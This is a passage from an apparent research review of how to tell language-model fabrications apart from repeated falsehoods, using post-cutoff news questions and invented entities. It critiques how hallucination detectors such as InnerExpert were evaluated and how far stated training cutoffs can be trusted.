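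The effect is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal point out that choosing a false statement from a list does not mean a model would produce it unprompted. In another version of the test, "none of the above" was the right choice, so the alternatives were presumably false too, and the main test measured a growing preference for one falsehood over others. But the models also chose "none of the above" 7.23 points less often after training on the false statement. The probability that they would write the statement in response to the original question also rose sharply, with no comparable rise for the held-out falsehoods.

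When a model first places Everest in Arizona, it is fabricating. If it repeats the claim because it trained on that attempt, the error is propagation, because the claim now has a source in the training data, even though the model wrote that source. Between 27 and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact, so there are many false claims to learn from. An evaluator who searched a published corpus would probably not find the claim, because developers do not normally release the attempts that a model writes during training. Under HALoGEN's scheme, the evaluator would then label the error type A or C, depending on whether the correct fact was in the corpus. Reinforcing a model's false claims in this way might also produce some self-consistent errors, although the study did not test for them.

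### Errors that return through published text

False claims can also reach later models through papers and web pages. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds technical but is nonsense. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers problems in scientific publishing, found it or a close variant in nearly two dozen articles. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers, suggested that it may have come from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" is in the left column opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

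Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, describe a second way the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" entered the literature. Two Iranian papers used it in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019, probably because of a translation error. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

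Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced it, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2 and may have been better at memorising rare phrases.

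It is also unclear how much the models helped the phrase spread. It became more common in the 2020s, which is consistent with authors using AI to write or translate, but mistranslation could also explain some of those papers. Elsevier at first told Retraction Watch that an editor accepted the phrase as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

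A search for this phrase would return very different documents, even though a rare phrase should be the easiest kind of falsehood to trace. The 1959 article never mentions such a technique, so a garbled scan of it fits HALoGEN's idea of a claim taken out of context. A paper that lists the technique among its methods makes a false claim, and a model that repeats that claim propagates an error. News reports about the mistake also contain the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues note that a keyword filter would remove legitimate references to the phrase, including their own article.

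Invented references are a clearer case of model output entering the literature. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a Nature analysis by Naddaf and Quill, suggests that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid AI-generated references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 such references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The analysis classed 66 of them as total fabrications.

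An invented reference becomes harder to recognise once other authors copy it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) looked up cited titles in Google Scholar and accepted a title as valid if consistent evidence showed that several papers had cited it. This rule avoids flagging genuine works with poor records, but it would also accept a fabricated title that enough people had copied. Some references had no match even before language models, so the study counts only the excess over that earlier rate. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar and argues that a language model may not have invented it.

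The original source may also disappear while copies of its claim remain. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the two fake studies of bixonimania are no longer on the preprint server. By then, three researchers in India had cited them as genuine in the journal Cureus, which later retracted the paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. A model could have learned the claim from any of these texts, and a search of today's web might not find the ones it learned from.

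Recycling also means that an evaluator has to check the date of every match. If a scientist copied an invented reference from a chatbot into a paper, the paper contains the false claim the evaluator is looking for, but it cannot have been the source of the chatbot's answer. It could still become a source for a later model trained on it.

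## Using questions about events after training

An evaluator who cannot search a model's training data can ask about events that happened after the developer collected the data. If the data end in 2024, they cannot contain a false report of a football match played in 2026, so a wrong score for that match is probably a fabrication. This method works even for commercial models whose data are private, and the evaluator does not risk overlooking a reworded source.

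Few studies of hallucination try to separate kinds of error. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five major venues and found that 23% treated detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish the two, but only four said their own work did.

### The argument from timing

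The argument applies to post-cutoff questions, whose answers depend on an event after the tested model's knowledge cutoff. It has two premises:

1. Timing: the answer did not exist when the developer collected the training data.
2. No text: nobody gives the model any text about the event, either in the prompt or through a search.

If both hold, the model cannot have copied a specific wrong answer from a false report of the event. The answer has to be specific because a model that declines to answer, or says something too vague to be false, has not invented anything.

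*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) gives an example from an April 2025 news quiz, which asked on which luxury cruise ship more than 240 people had recently caught norovirus. The answer was the Queen Mary 2, but Gemma 4, an open model from Google, named the Celebrity Eclipse when it had no article to consult. If Gemma's training data ended before the outbreak, no page in that data could have attributed the outbreak to the wrong ship.

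Even then, the name could come from an old report about a different outbreak, because the argument rules out only false reports of the event in question. It also assumes that nobody published a false account in advance, such as a confident forecast of the wrong election winner. Several complications can therefore weaken the argument, at different points:

| Complication | What it affects |
|---|---|
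| The training data run past the stated cutoff | Timing premise |
| The question is new but asks about an older fact | Timing premise |
| People knew the answer in advance, as with a scheduled event | Timing premise |
| The question contains a false assumption | No-text premise |
| The evaluator supplies a document | No-text premise |
| A false forecast or rumour appeared before the event | Step from the premises to the conclusion |
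| The model repeats an older answer | Step from "no false report" to "fabrication" |

### Tests of whether models keep up with the news

Researchers first collected questions about recent events to see whether systems could answer them, rather than to study hallucination. Every Saturday, *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) published about 30 multiple-choice questions from that week's news quizzes by CNN, The Week and USA Today, and tested GPT-3 on them both alone and with articles from a Google search. Over the year to June 2023, GPT-3 chose the right option 45% of the time alone and 67% of the time with the articles. When it had to write the answer itself, it matched the reference exactly 15% of the time alone and 35% of the time with the articles.

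Kasai and colleagues took the gap as showing how much a model gains from current information. A study of fabrication would use the wrong answers GPT-3 gave without articles, but not all of these satisfy the timing premise. The researchers estimate that 10–12% of the questions do not need recent information. For example, when Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, a quiz asked what year the browser had first appeared. Web pages had discussed that date for decades, so a model could have learned a wrong one from them.

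FreshQA departs further from the argument. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) wrote FreshQA's 600 questions to test current knowledge and promised to keep the answers up to date. A quarter of the questions have answers that almost never change, such as the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping. Another quarter have answers that change over several years, and another quarter have answers that change within a year or less, so stale answers are likely. ChatGPT often began such answers by noting that its knowledge ended in September 2021.

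The remaining quarter of the questions contain false assumptions. One asks for the text of Donald Trump's first tweet in 2022 after Elon Musk lifted his ban from Twitter, although Trump did not tweet that year. A model that writes such a tweet has invented its wording, but the user supplied the false claim that the tweet existed. Questions like this break the premise that the model has no text to repeat, even when the evaluator provides no document.

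A model can also answer a question about later events correctly using outdated information. Vu and colleagues point out that *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama series in 2020 and was again the latest winner when they wrote their paper. A model trained in 2021 could therefore give the right answer based on the 2020 award. Such lucky answers don't affect the argument about wrong answers, but they do affect AUROC, which is higher when a detector treats them as safe.

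### Checking what the model already knows

A developer's stated cutoff can be too early or too late. A cutoff that is too early is the more serious problem for the timing premise, because the training data could include false reports from after that date along with true ones. Vu and colleagues confirmed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been trained on information from after their stated cutoffs.

A model's accuracy can also fall before its stated cutoff. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo dated questions from RealTime QA without any articles. Its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, although OpenAI gave its cutoff as December 2023. They suggest that developers' dates are conservative and that the effective cutoff varies between sources. To be safe, an evaluator can use questions about events several months after the stated date, and run a similar test to check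 that accuracy has already fallen by then.

However, a model can still score above chance on questions about events after its training. GPT-4 Turbo stayed above 25% on such questions with four options, probably because common sense was enough to rule out some of the wrong ones. A few correct answers on a multiple-choice test are therefore weak evidence that the model was trained on news of the events.

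*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a more direct check. The study required false claims that GPT-4o-mini had no knowledge of, so the researchers asked the model when each of 20 events had happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event and what it could recall. They kept only the eight events, such as the 2024 Paris Olympics, that the model placed after its cutoff and could recall no facts about. As the study acknowledges, this check relies on the model's own reports. A model might recall nothing when asked about an event in general but still repeat a false detail when a more specific question prompts it.

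The same study illustrates the problem of earlier rumours. For the Olympics and three of the other events, 55–63% of the false claims were classified as "no basis". For the 2024 World Economic Forum the share was only 17%, and according to the study, conspiracy stories about the forum predate the cutoff. A model can have no information about the 2024 meeting and still have learned many falsehoods that fit it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing one-off events, such as the collapse of a bridge.

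### Using dates to label hallucinations

*The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) uses cutoffs to build training data for hallucination detectors. It takes sentences from new Wikipedia articles whose references were all dated after 22 February 2024. GPT-4o turned each sentence into a question, and Llama 2 and Mistral models answered it twice, once with the passage containing the answer in the prompt and once with an unrelated passage.

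Ridder and Schilling count a statement as fabricated if neither the training data nor the supplied text supports it, even if it is true. Their dataset doesn't meet the premise that models receive no text, but they know exactly what text each model received. GPT-4o labelled the answers by comparing each sentence with the Wikipedia passage, so the date alone did not determine the labels. It labelled about 21% of the sentences from Llama 2 7B and about 10% from Mistral 7B as hallucinated. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states reached accuracies of up to 75%.

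Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025) relied much more heavily on dates in *Hallucination Detection*. They used GPT-4 to write 64 questions about the period from September 2022 to September 2023. Llama 2's pretraining data ended in September 2022 and Llama 3's in December 2023, so they assumed that Llama 2 would hallucinate and Llama 3 would answer correctly. They labelled every answer according to which model wrote it.

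They then collected up to 16 answers per question from each model, extracted keywords and converted them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. Their method classified a new answer by measuring its distance from all the earlier ones and checking which group's typical distances it fitted better. The best setting classified 66% of test answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

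The labels may be wrong for both models. Ricco and colleagues acknowledge that some of Llama 3's answers may have been wrong. Llama 2 could also have been right, because most of the questions are very broad. One is which major sports events took place in the period, and the men's football World Cup in Qatar had been scheduled years before Llama 2's cutoff. Another is how global temperatures were changing. Neither question satisfies the timing premise, and both allow answers too vague to count as fabrications.

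A more basic problem is that all the "hallucinated" answers came from one model and all the "genuine" ones from another. The method could have reached 66% by recognising the models' writing styles, and Ricco and colleagues expected answers from the same model to lie closer together. They could have tested this by asking both models about events before September 2022. If the method separated the answers equally well when both models could answer correctly, it would be detecting which model wrote an answer rather than whether the answer was hallucinated.

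Ricco and colleagues also compare their detector's 66% accuracy with other detectors' published accuracies on TruthfulQA, including 62% for semantic entropy. TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, while their own questions were meant to elicit fabrications, so even with perfect labels the comparison would not show which detector was better at catching either kind of error.

### How InnerExpert was tested

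Fonseca and colleagues, whose detector InnerExpert uses a model's internal signals, state the argument from timing most explicitly. They note in a footnote that some wrong answers faithfully repeat errors in the training data or in retrieved text, and that both sampling-based and internal-signal detectors treat such answers as low in uncertainty. They argue that testing on events after training reduces this problem because wrong answers to questions about those events are "predominantly fabrications". They infer this from the dates and do not count how many of the wrong answers were fabrications.

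Both tested models, OLMoE and Gemma 4, are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for every token (eight of 64 in OLMoE). InnerExpert records how evenly the router spreads its probability (router entropy), how closely the chosen experts' outputs agree and how many experts the answer has used so far, along with summaries of the hidden states and attention. A classifier uses these signals to score each token, and the answer gets the score of its most suspicious token. Router entropy alone had an average AUROC of only 0.33 on Gemma and 0.57 on OLMoE across five test sets, although Fonseca and colleagues had expected high entropy to be a sign of missing knowledge. XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, averaged 0.91 on Gemma and 0.88 on OLMoE when it used all the signals.

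They trained the classifier on 2,318 RealTime QA questions from 2024 and 2025, and tested it on 365 from January to June 2026. They call the later set "temporally out-of-distribution", which is true relative to the classifier's training questions. But the argument about fabrication requires the events to have happened after the tested models' own training data end. OLMoE dates from September 2024, so the 2026 questions meet this requirement by more than a year. Gemma 4 is newer, so the margin is smaller.

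OLMoE could not have learned the answers to questions about events in 2025 either, so many of the detector's training questions were also post-cutoff questions for this model. The detector had therefore already seen many errors of the kind on which it was tested. A high score on the 2026 questions shows that InnerExpert can handle more recent news, but it is little evidence of how the detector would perform if it had learned from a different kind of error.

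Each model answered every test question twice, once with a reference passage and once without. Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared each answer with the passage and labelled it as hallucinated or grounded. It labelled 397 of Gemma's 730 test answers and 635 of OLMoE's as hallucinated.

Only the answers given without a passage satisfy the no-text premise, but calculating an AUROC also requires correct answers, and the model gives few of those without a passage. Of the 2,318 answers OLMoE gave to the 2024–2025 questions without a passage, GLM-5.1 labelled only six correct. Fonseca and colleagues score answers with and without a passage together, so a detector may score higher by recognising whether the model had a passage. Some of GLM-5.1's labels are also wrong.

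### Scores on recent news and on misconceptions

Fonseca and colleagues also tested the detectors on 200 questions from TruthfulQA. If most errors about recent news are fabrications and most errors on TruthfulQA repeat popular misconceptions, uncertainty-based detectors should perform clearly better on the news. These are the AUROCs for whole answers:

| Detector | Gemma, 2026 news | Gemma, TruthfulQA | OLMoE, 2026 news | OLMoE, TruthfulQA |
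|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnerExpert (XGBoost) | 0.938 | 0.974 | 0.928 | 0.825 |
| HaluNet | 0.937 | 0.952 | 0.953 | 0.778 |
| Semantic uncertainty | 0.614 | 0.597 | 0.803 | 0.877 |
| Semantic Energy | 0.553 | 0.452 | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.713 | 0.788 | 0.812 | 0.869 |
| Perplexity | 0.562 | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.113 |

HaluNet is a neural network trained on token probabilities, entropies and hidden states. Semantic uncertainty is an earlier name for semantic entropy, computed here from five samples per question. The SelfCheckGPT row uses a version that checks for contradictions between samples.

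The uncertainty-based detectors did not consistently do better on the news questions. Semantic uncertainty did better by 0.017 for Gemma but worse by 0.074 for OLMoE, and SelfCheckGPT did worse for both models. Semantic Energy improved by 0.10 for Gemma, but only from slightly below chance to slightly above it, and it barely changed for OLMoE.

The comparison is a weak test of the claim that errors about later events are mostly fabrications, so these results don't refute it. GLM-5.1 graded only 19 of OLMoE's 400 TruthfulQA answers as correct, so a single correct answer can change the AUROC by as much as 1/19, or about 0.05. The question sets also differ in subject and wording, and some errors on TruthfulQA may be guesses. The experiments with fictional people also showed that even a set made up entirely of fabrications isn't always easy for these detectors.

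InnerExpert's score of 0.974 for Gemma on TruthfulQA is hard to reconcile with the footnote. If internal-signal detectors missed falsehoods repeated from sources by design, they should score low on a test of misconceptions. InnerExpert may score well because, like the probes trained on correctness, it learns from labels of right and wrong answers and so can flag an answer even when the model is confident. But the score could also come from errors that were not misconceptions, or from differences between the prompts.

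Perplexity scored only 0.18 on OLMoE's news answers, so it mostly ranked the right and wrong answers in reverse order. A model's lack of knowledge alone would not produce that pattern. The right and wrong answers probably differed in some other way, such as length or style, which makes it harder to attribute any of the scores to fabrication alone.

### Questions about things that do not exist

An evaluator can avoid cutoffs by asking about something invented. To create such questions, Bang and colleagues recombined parts of real species and medicine names into 8,000 new ones and checked these against databases of real names. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, and ran web searches to confirm that none existed.

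A model fails if its answer treats the invented thing as real. Mistral 7B failed on 95% of the recombined names and 78% of the invented businesses, events and products. The rates were 66% and 19% for GPT-4o, and 11% and 2% for Llama 3.1 405B. Recombined names may be harder to recognise as invented because their parts are real. In one example, a Claude model described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico. Several real Mexican plants have the second name *brandegeei*, so the model may have inferred the country from it, but no source describes this plant because it does not exist.

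In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a larger set of more than 60,000 invented terms and names, including "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those with no exact match in Dolma, a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. OLMo 7B, one of the 21 models they tested, was trained on Dolma, so for this model the evaluator can check the pretraining data directly instead of relying on a date or a stand-in corpus.

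An exact search can still miss a real thing that people usually describe in other words. One of the supposedly nonexistent terms is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a drug that can damage the skin. A model that explains the phrase may therefore give accurate information, which the benchmark counts as a hallucination.

The failure rate also depends on how the question is worded. The six models that Jung and Gonen tested on the full set failed an average of 16% of the time when asked whether a thing existed, but 33% when asked what it meant. The second question implies that the thing is real, as the prompts about invented historical meetings did, so an evaluator who wants to satisfy the no-text premise should count only the details that a model adds.

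Failure rates also differed widely between models, with Llama 3.1 8B failing on 7% of the questions and Gemma 3 12B on 73%. However, models that often declined to discuss invented things also tended to decline more often to discuss real ones, so a low failure rate may reflect general caution more than an ability to recognise what does not exist.

Questions about invented things are probably a better guarantee of fabrication than questions about recent news, because an answer about real people and places can draw on older reports about them. But they are less convenient for testing detectors, because the only good response is to decline or to point out that the thing doesn't exist. To calculate an AUROC, an evaluator has to add questions about real things, and a detector might then score well just by recognising unfamiliar names.

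Fictional news is a compromise. Glockner and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 15 timelines of ten events each, with invented people and organisations, and then to generate news articles and questions about them. They wanted to test whether models reason correctly from the articles. Without the articles, the questions would resemble a quiz on news that no model could have seen, as long as developers kept the dataset out of their training data. Glockner and colleagues encrypted the released dataset to help keep it out.

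### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

To find out whether the cutoff itself changes a detector's performance, a researcher would need similar questions about events before and after it. TruthfulQA cannot be the pre-cutoff set in a comparison with a news quiz, because the two differ in much more than date. A study of forecasting shows how to make a closer comparison.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions after both cutoffs,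 the two models scored about the same, at 0.23 and 0.21.

Each model's performance also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, and the two changes occurred at different dates. Human forecasters found the earlier and later questions almost equally difficult, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243. These results are strong evidence that the models did worse because they lacked the information, not because the later questions were harder.

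Researchers sometimes use old events and tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li and colleagues also tested this approach, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between questions before and after the cutoff. The models' written reasoning usually did not mention later events, even though information about the outcomes still improved their forecasts. Adding such an instruction therefore does not make questions about old events equivalent to questions about events after the cutoff.

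The same design would work for hallucination detectors. RealTime QA has published similar questions since 2022, so a researcher could ask one model about events before and after its training cutoff, without giving it a passage in either case. For older models, another possible source is StreamingQA, which *OKBench* (2025) describes as drawing on 14 years of dated news. Errors about events before the cutoff could include false reports repeated from the training data, which should be absent from errors about later events. Correct answers about later events are rare, so the researcher could compare both groups of errors with the same set of correct answers.

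Suppose a detector's AUROC is 0.85 for errors after the cutoff and 0.78 for errors before it. If the detector can do no better than guess on propagated falsehoods, and they make up a fraction *w* of the earlier errors, then

0.85(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.78

and *w* is 0.2. A fifth of the earlier errors would then be propagation. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the detector finds other errors equally easy to spot on both sides of the cutoff. That may be wrong, since a model that half remembers an event may make more confident guesses than one that has never heard of it. Asking a second model with a later cutoff the same questions would provide a partial check. If its score changed on the same date as the first model's, the questions had probably changed. If it changed at the second model's own cutoff, the difference would have more to do with what each model had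 learned.

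## What a wrong answer to a post-training question can still be

Comparing a model's errors on questions about events before and after its training cutoff works only if the cutoff date is right and the later errors are fabrications. But the model may have seen a report of the event, given an answer that was true until recently, or attached an old rumour to a new event. Sometimes a true answer has been mislabelled as wrong.

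### How far to trust a stated cutoff

Developers publish a cutoff date to warn users that a model may lack later information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the cutoff does not guarantee the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only the pretraining data, and the developer may have collected user preferences and other post-training material after it.

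The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, a date announced only a week beforehand. This could be a leak of information from after the stated cutoff, but the press had been discussing a November visit since October, so the model may have guessed the date.

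*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured cutoffs instead of relying on developers for them. A language model drew about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713, roughly seven for each week, trying to exclude any that a model could have answered before the news came out. The same language model then scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answers, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score fell abruptly.

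| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

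GPT-3.5 Turbo is the most worrying case for the timing premise. Its second drop came seven months after OpenAI's stated cutoff, which suggests that it had learned about some events in between. An evaluator who trusted the stated date could have concluded that the model fabricated a claim when it was repeating a false report from those months.

A drop in score that comes before a model's stated cutoff is harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Its training data may include some text from those ten months, and a few articles would be enough to teach it a false claim. Refusals can also look like a lack of knowledge. Between its two drops, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer nearly half of the questions, up from 29% before the first drop, so part of its fall in score may reflect caution.

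The measured cutoff also depends on the subject. Pęzik and colleagues found drops for Llama 3.3 70B in February and September 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which tests whether models are suitable for evaluating financial forecasts on past data, the same model's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. Its developer gives December 2023 as the cutoff. Ai2 (2025), the institute behind the OLMo models, describes research that offers one explanation: even a recent web crawl contains many outdated pages, so a model's knowledge is fresher on some topics than on others.

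The safest choice for the timing premise is therefore the latest plausible date. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date as an upper limit. Even the release date can be too early if the developer later adds facts to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

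Tests that compare several models need a rule for handling their different cutoffs. *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes a question for any model whose cutoff falls after the question's estimated start date, so a question can count for one model and not for another. *BioStudyBench* (2026) instead takes the latest cutoff among its eight models, which was June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, and applies it to all of them. It dates each biomedical paper by its earliest appearance, including as a preprint, and this ruled out 95 candidates. News questions need the same check, because an article may report something already public.

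Telling a model to ignore later events fell short in the forecasting study by Li and colleagues, and a different prompt can make this work better, but not reliably. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred. They told it to act as if its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, so the required answer was "no". With a plain instruction, it complied 72% of the time. Compliance rose to about 90% when the model first had to restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. With the same method, GPT-4o reached only 66% on questions where the later event mattered indirectly.

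The word "temporal" in the InnerExpert test refers to the detector's training questions, so one has to check the dates of OLMoE and Gemma 4 separately. They are fairly reassuring, because both models' pretraining data end well before the test questions, which begin in January 2026. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, 2024) announced that model on 4 September 2024, so even its release came almost 16 months before the first test questions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a pretraining cutoff of January 2025, which leaves about a year, although post-training may have used later text.

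Gemma's cutoff is a bigger problem for the questions Fonseca and colleagues used to train the detector. Those from 2024 fall within Gemma's pretraining period, so some of its errors on them could be propagation. The norovirus outbreak on the Queen Mary 2 happened only a few months after the cutoff. The 2026 questions will also go out of date as a test, and they would be almost useless for Claude Opus 5.5, whose cutoff is at the end of the same period.

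### Answers that were true at the cutoff

When asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model may reply that he is still alive as of 2025. Foreman died on 21 March 2025. Pęzik and colleagues use this example to show how an automatic evaluator might give a false answer a high score because it seems reasonable. Such an answer can also combine stale information with fabrication. Before Foreman's death, every accurate source would have supported the claim that he was alive, so that part of the answer is stale. But if the model's data ended in 2024, "as of 2025" has no source.

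Fonseca and colleagues publish an example in which the answer may have been only a day or two out of date. A question from 5 January 2024 asked who had beaten the teenager Luke Littler in the final of the world darts championship. Given no evidence, Gemma replied that the tournament was still going on and that Littler was a finalist. An article from the eve of the final would have said much the same. Gemma's pretraining data run to January 2025, so it could have learned this from an accurate report and failed to use the later result.

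Other answers deny that anything happened. OLMoE, for instance, answered that as of 3 April 2025 nobody had reported a norovirus outbreak on a luxury cruise ship. Its prompt included the current date, and it answered as though its knowledge extended that far. No older source contains this claim about April 2025, so the answer is closer to a fabrication than to a stale fact, even though it contains no invented ship or number. Evaluators should count such denials separately, because a detector that recognises their standard wording might not help catch invented names.

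A model can also give old information when the question doesn't ask about an event. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers required intervention. The European Union had set its limit at that level in February 2024. The model's answer relied on older American standards with higher thresholds and included no caveat that they might be out of date.

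Evaluators can identify many stale answers by writing down, before the test, the answer that was correct at the cutoff, such as the previous winner of a championship. Since a model's knowledge may become sparse well before its cutoff, they should also list several earlier winners. An easier approach is to avoid questions about titles, records and living people, and ask about one-off details that had no earlier answer, such as the name of a ship involved in a particular outbreak.

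### Old stories about new events

A model that has learned nothing about an event may still have learned falsehoods that fit it. The October 2026 study *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* shows how hard it is to find events without such a history. Only 8 of its 20 events passed the researchers' check that GPT-4o-mini, whose cutoff is October 2023, had learned nothing about them. Many of the other 12 were new developments in long-running stories, including climate change, COVID-19 and supposed illnesses from 5G masts.

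The researchers then had GPT-4o write 800 false claims about the eight remaining events. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether each claim was true and what it based its verdict on:

| Reported basis | Claims |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 |
| Specific facts from training | 1 |

The share with no basis was only 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum in Davos, compared with up to 63% for other events. The model's responses therefore indicated some relevant earlier knowledge for about five-sixths of the claims about Davos. The study's example is the knowledge that the Forum does not implant microchips in people.

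These figures show how relevant older text can be to a question about a new event. They do not measure how often the model would repeat an old falsehood, because its task was to judge claims, and a model that can identify a conspiracy theory as false should be less likely to repeat it. If a model's answer did include the claim that delegates in 2024 discussed compulsory microchips, the story would come from a false source, but the link to that year's meeting might be invented.

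The check also seems to have let through an event that was not new. Project 2025, a plan for reorganising the American government, was one of the eight events the model reported as unknown, but the study's own list of true claims says it was founded in 2022, well before the cutoff. Some false stories about it could have been in the training data.

Models are poor judges of what they have learned. According to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, GPT-5 answered 76% of a set of factual questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. Among the facts it said it did not know, it was correct on 75% of those from the period its knowledge covered and 33% of later ones. When told to answer as of an earlier date, it claimed to know 1% of the facts instead of 39%, but its accuracy barely changed. An evaluator who kept every event GPT-5 said it did not know would therefore keep many that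 it knew.

A better check is a no-context probe that asks for details of the event and compares the model's accuracy with guessing. This probe cannot reveal an old rumour, but the evaluator could look for one by asking the same question about an earlier event of the same kind. If a model gives the same false account of the Davos meetings in 2022 and 2024, it probably did not invent the story for the later one. The story could still be a strong default, like giving Paris as the French painter's birthplace, so the evaluator would also need to search for it in older text.

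### Which questions the model chooses to answer

A model can give a wrong answer only to a question it attempts, and models differ enormously in how many they attempt. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. On questions after the last measured drop, the refusal rate ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At those rates, Gemma would attempt about 174 of 200 such questions and Gemini about two.

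Those answers are unlikely to come from a random selection of the questions. A cautious model probably answers when something makes it confident, such as an outdated fact, a familiar rumour or a strong default. A smaller share of its few errors might then be plain guesses, and the errors might be harder for uncertainty-based detectors to catch. In the rewording experiment by Kim and colleagues, the firm errors that remained once models could admit ignorance were harder to detect.

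Further training can change how many wrong answers there are to study, even when the underlying model is the same. Mistral Small 3.2 attempted only 15 of the questions about 2025 and got all of them wrong. Pęzik and colleagues also tested PLLuM, which started from this model and received more training. On 252 questions after its cutoff, PLLuM earned full marks 20 times, partial marks about 27 times and zero about 205 times. An analysis of fabrication would have only 15 wrong answers from Mistral Small 3.2 but possibly many more from PLLuM, depending on how many of its zeros were refusals.

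Refusals can also be counted as correct answers. One of Fonseca and colleagues' training questions, about a new restaurant in Rehoboth Beach, Delaware, had an empty evidence field. Gemma's reply was a statement that it had no information and a request for more details, which the judge labelled "grounded". OLMoE's reply was that no new restaurant had officially opened, followed by the names of existing ones, and the judge labelled it "hallucinated". With labels like these, a detector can raise its AUROC by recognising refusal phrases. Google DeepMind added examples of hedging and refusal to Gemma 4's post-training, so the problem may affect Gemma more than older models.

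To prevent this, an evaluator should report refusals as a separate outcome and give each kind of error as a share of all questions as well as of all answers. Comparisons between two models are fairest on the questions both attempted. Running the test again and requiring an answer every time would produce more errors to study. Many of them would be guesses that users would normally never see, so the second run is a better measure of how detectors handle guesses than of how often the model misleads people.

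### Labels that record support instead of truth

GLM-5.1, the language model that labelled the InnerExpert data, received a question, a passage of evidence and an answer. Its instructions defined one label as "hallucinated/unsupported" and the other as "grounded/correct", which did not separate whether the evidence supported an answer from whether the answer was true.

In one published example, Gemma and OLMoE were asked who had won Director of the Year at the Palm Springs film festival awards in January 2024. The evidence said that the director of *Barbie* had received the award from the film's stars, but did not name her. Gemma correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", filling the gap with a fact from its training. OLMoE was given the same passage and wrongly named Liesl Tommy as the director of *Barbie*. GLM-5.1 labelled both answers as hallucinated.

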